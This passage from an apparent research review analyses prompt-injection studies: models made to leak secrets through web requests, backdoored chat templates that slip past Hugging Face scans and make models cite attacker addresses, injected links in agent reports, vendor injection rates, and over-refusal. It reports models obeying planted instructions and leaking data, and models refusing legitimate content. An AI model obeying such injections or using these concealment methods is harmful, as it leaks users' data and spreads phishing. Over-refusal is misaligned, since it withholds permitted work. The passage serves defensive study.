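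The model contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88% (the abstract gives a probability of about 0.89). It never did so in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the injections clearly caused the requests. Simple instructions worked at least 96% of the time, compared with 60% to 90% for more elaborate ones meant to hide the data from filters.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the final reply looked harmless, but the model had already sent the request through its web tool. A safety check of the reply alone would have missed that request. A test that looks only for the attacker's link in the reply would also miss attacks in which the model opens the address without writing the link.

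The 88% includes every request to the server, whether or not it contained the secret. The first request contained recognisable private data in 96.7% of runs with simple instructions, but in 26.3% with elaborate ones. Lan and colleagues treat this drop as successful concealment, but their figures do not separate well-hidden data from data the model failed to send.

They also compared defences against one of the simple attacks, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model never to obey web content reduced how often it contacted the server from 100% to 67%. Marking the outside text as untrusted made no difference by itself, and using both measures gave 57%. The gap between 67% and 57% is only three runs, so it may be chance. A domain allowlist stopped every request, but the test used an attacker's domain that was plainly not on the list and included no relay.

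Two filters examined requests only after the model had written them, so they should not have affected how often it attempted them, yet attempts fell to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other. The researchers suggest that the model avoided the kind of request the second filter looked for, but they do not explain how information about the filter could have reached the model. This unexplained drop makes their comparison of filters less reliable than their main result.

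Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they made the attack easy by putting the secret in plain view and giving the model minimal instructions, and that they tested only one model. They also argue that the success rate is a lower limit because their injections were crude. That is reasonable for this model in this setup, but it doesn't follow for other models. They suspect that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. The results for current commercial models suggest otherwise, but developers trained those models specifically to resist injections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

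### Models told to cite a chosen address

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests links more directly. A chat template is a small program that accompanies a downloadable model and formats each conversation for it. Anyone who redistributes the model can alter the template without changing the model itself. In this study, an altered template instructed the model to cite a particular address whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase.

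The researchers tested 18 open models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used the original and altered templates, each with and without the phrase, and asked general-knowledge questions where a citation would seem natural. No model cited the address in any of the three conditions where the added instruction was inactive. When it was active, the models displayed the address in about 90% of replies on average. Two versions that hid the address in the reply had lower rates of 81% and 67%.

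The researchers chose the address in advance, and the models never produced it in the other three conditions, so the researchers could attribute its appearance to the instruction. When Netcraft asked models for login pages, by contrast, it could not tell in advance which wrong addresses they might invent.

The altered template placed its instruction where a developer's instructions normally go, and a model that ranks instructions by source is supposed to follow those. The 90% therefore does not measure how often a model would obey a hostile web page. Training a model to rank instructions by source cannot protect users from someone who can forge the source. Users need to know that the model file is genuine, which is difficult at present. Fogel and colleagues found that their altered files passed all the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

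### Links in a research agent's report

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, from NVIDIA and Lakera, tested hostile text that arrived as outside content. The agent searched documents and the web, summarised what it found, refined the summary and wrote a report. Its legitimate task was either to review research on cystic fibrosis or to analyse Amazon's finances. The researchers inserted the hostile text directly into the search results, so the scores don't reflect how hard it would be for an attacker to get a page into those results.

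The study used 22 scenarios, with 21 attacks for each, and ran every attack five times. Two scenarios told the agent to include markdown links and follow instructions about them, and another told it to add an unrelated phishing link. A program could score the phishing scenario by searching the report for the exact address. For the markdown scenarios, another AI model judged whether the attack had succeeded completely, partly or not at all. On a sample of 99 reports from the whole study, the judging model's score matched a person's 77% of the time and was within half a point of it 98% of the time.

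Across all the scenarios that used outside content, the average risk score fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. The paper reports that the two later steps reduced the risk by 68% and 65%, but the scores fit only if those percentages are the risk that remained after each step, which means each step removed about a third. The agent seems to have dropped some hostile material as part of its normal rewriting. Even so, the researchers found it fairly easy to make the agent include unrelated links, and had expected more resistance from a model designed for reasoning.

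The researchers then instructed the agent to leave out off-topic links and text in its last step. This roughly halved the average risk in the scenarios they retested, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in each scenario. Because the instruction excludes links based on relevance rather than purpose, a hostile link that resembled a genuine source might still get through. The researchers did not measure whether the instruction made the agent leave out useful references, which would be a serious fault in a research report.

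### Injection results for current models

The two studies that measured links directly used open models from 2025 or earlier. Developers' system cards cover newer models, but they generally report whether an injection led an agent to do something harmful, without separate figures for links in replies.

OpenAI reports two main injection tests for GPT-6 Astra. The first uses attacks supplied by GPT-Red and averages the results over all queries. The second uses 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions that the security company Gray Swan held in early 2026. The agent has to write code, use tools or operate a computer, and the attacks aim at harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. The result is the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

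*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes the competition behind this kind of test. Participants had to hijack the agent and keep the user from noticing. In results published in March, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) list contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. This makes the benchmark more credible than a company's private test, though not wholly independent of the companies whose models it measures.

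Anthropic's cards include tests that give attackers many attempts. Digital Applied (2026) cites a result from the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, from a test in which attackers adapted their methods to a coding agent and had 200 attempts at each scenario. VentureBeat reports another result from the card of 5 February 2026, which separates results by agent type, number of attempts and safeguards in use.

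| Model or card | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's attacks, averaged per query | 0.21% | 3.77% previously |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | 0.41% | 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Anthropic's card of February 2026 | One attempt, without safeguards | 17.8% | |
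| Anthropic's card of February 2026 | Within 200 attempts, without safeguards | 78.6% | 57.1% with safeguards |

Anthropic has since released stronger models. Its September 2026 card described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

These figures do not support a ranking of companies, because the attacks and the methods of counting differ. Even the two results for GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% and 8.5%, differ by a factor of 40. The number of attempts explains only part of this gap. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, not 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks may have been harder to resist, or GPT-Red's attacks may have been more familiar to the model, which had trained against them.

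The Gray Swan result also does not measure the effect of training alone, because OpenAI describes the version it tested as "safeguards-enabled". People wrote those attacks months before OpenAI released Astra, so attackers who could study Astra and adjust their methods might do better.

Comparisons within one test are more informative. On GPT-Red's attacks, the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models scored close to the maximum on them. In another test, OpenAI seeded a simulated message board with harmful instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

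Some leaks involve no attacker, so a model that refuses attackers' instructions can still expose data. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. Astra exposed data in 4.3% of these tests, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI added a policy on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, while Astra's was almost unchanged at 4.5%. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

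### What a 1% success rate means

OpenAI says most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. In September 2025 Willison repeated his view that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that get through.

Even a small failure rate might matter if an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, that chance is about 10% for 10 attempts, about 63% for 100, and more than 99% for 459. At Astra's 0.21%, it would be about 19% for 100 attempts, and an attacker would need about 330 attempts for a 50% chance.

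But real attempts are seldom independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works 1% of the time, or that one attack in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who repeats a failed attack will keep failing, but one who tries 100 different attacks, chosen at random from a large collection, still has a 63% chance of finding one that works and can then reuse it.

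Anthropic's results from February show that the simple formula, which treats attempts as independent, can greatly exaggerate the effect of repetition. With a 17.8% success rate for one attempt, 200 independent attempts would be practically certain to succeed. The observed rate after 200 attempts was still high, at 78.6%, but about eight independent attempts would achieve the same rate. Perhaps attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and always failed in others.

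Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they can test attacks on their own accounts and revise the ones that fail. If criminals had used Radware's ShadowLeak attack, a victim would have received only the final version, not the drafts that the agent refused. The average success rate across all the drafts would therefore have understated the victim's risk.

Defenders can also learn from repeated attempts. A vendor may notice the failures and block the sender or improve the model, and an employee who receives 100 strange emails may report them. A laboratory test that allows 200 attempts without consequences omits these responses. An attacker can avoid alerting the employee by rehearsing on a private account, but the vendor may still notice because its systems process each attempt.

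OpenAI's statement concerns the share of known attacks that fail, while Willison asks whether a determined attacker can eventually succeed. Willison's question should matter more to a company with a confidential contract, because one successful attack is enough to leak it. OpenAI evidently accepts this, since it uses its exact-URL check as a backup in case the model fails to refuse.

For bulk phishing, the average rate at which the model repeats lures matters more. If criminals send the same number of lures and the model repeats a twentieth as many, far fewer people will see one. Email providers already accept filters that miss a small share of hostile messages. Trained refusal also matters more against lures than against data theft, because exact-URL checks address only theft, but lures are harder for the model to judge.

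OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a person could, but says that using such a model is not always feasible or worth the cost. Many products run on smaller, cheaper models, so the best result in a system card may not apply to the assistant someone is using.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model could resist every injection by refusing to read outside content, but nobody would want to use it. Less extreme versions of this failure are harder to notice. An assistant might leave the registration link out of the conference summary, or refuse to summarise a security article because it quotes an injection. A programmer who asks an agent to follow a project's installation guide wants it to obey instructions that somebody else wrote.

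Fogel and colleagues tested a defence that adds a warning to the model's prompt. On one small model, it reduced the success rate of their template attack from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its ordinary tasks, even when there was no attack. The attack success rate alone would have made the defence look like an improvement. The defence relied on the prompt rather than on training, and its designers had intended it for a different kind of injection.

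Developers measure over-refusal, mainly for requests users make themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and was less likely to refuse harmless ones, so training can improve both.

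Those results do not measure how often a model ignores a useful link or a legitimate instruction in a document. To measure that, researchers would need pairs of similar documents, one with a link the user would want and the other with a link that serves an attacker. They could then count how often the model repeated each link.

Small error rates matter here as well, because hostile pages are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly eight pages in every million. A model that wrongly refused or altered one ordinary page in 1,000 would mishandle about 1,000 pages in every million. A company whose staff receive targeted attacks by email would see a larger share of hostile messages, but genuine emails would still far outnumber them.
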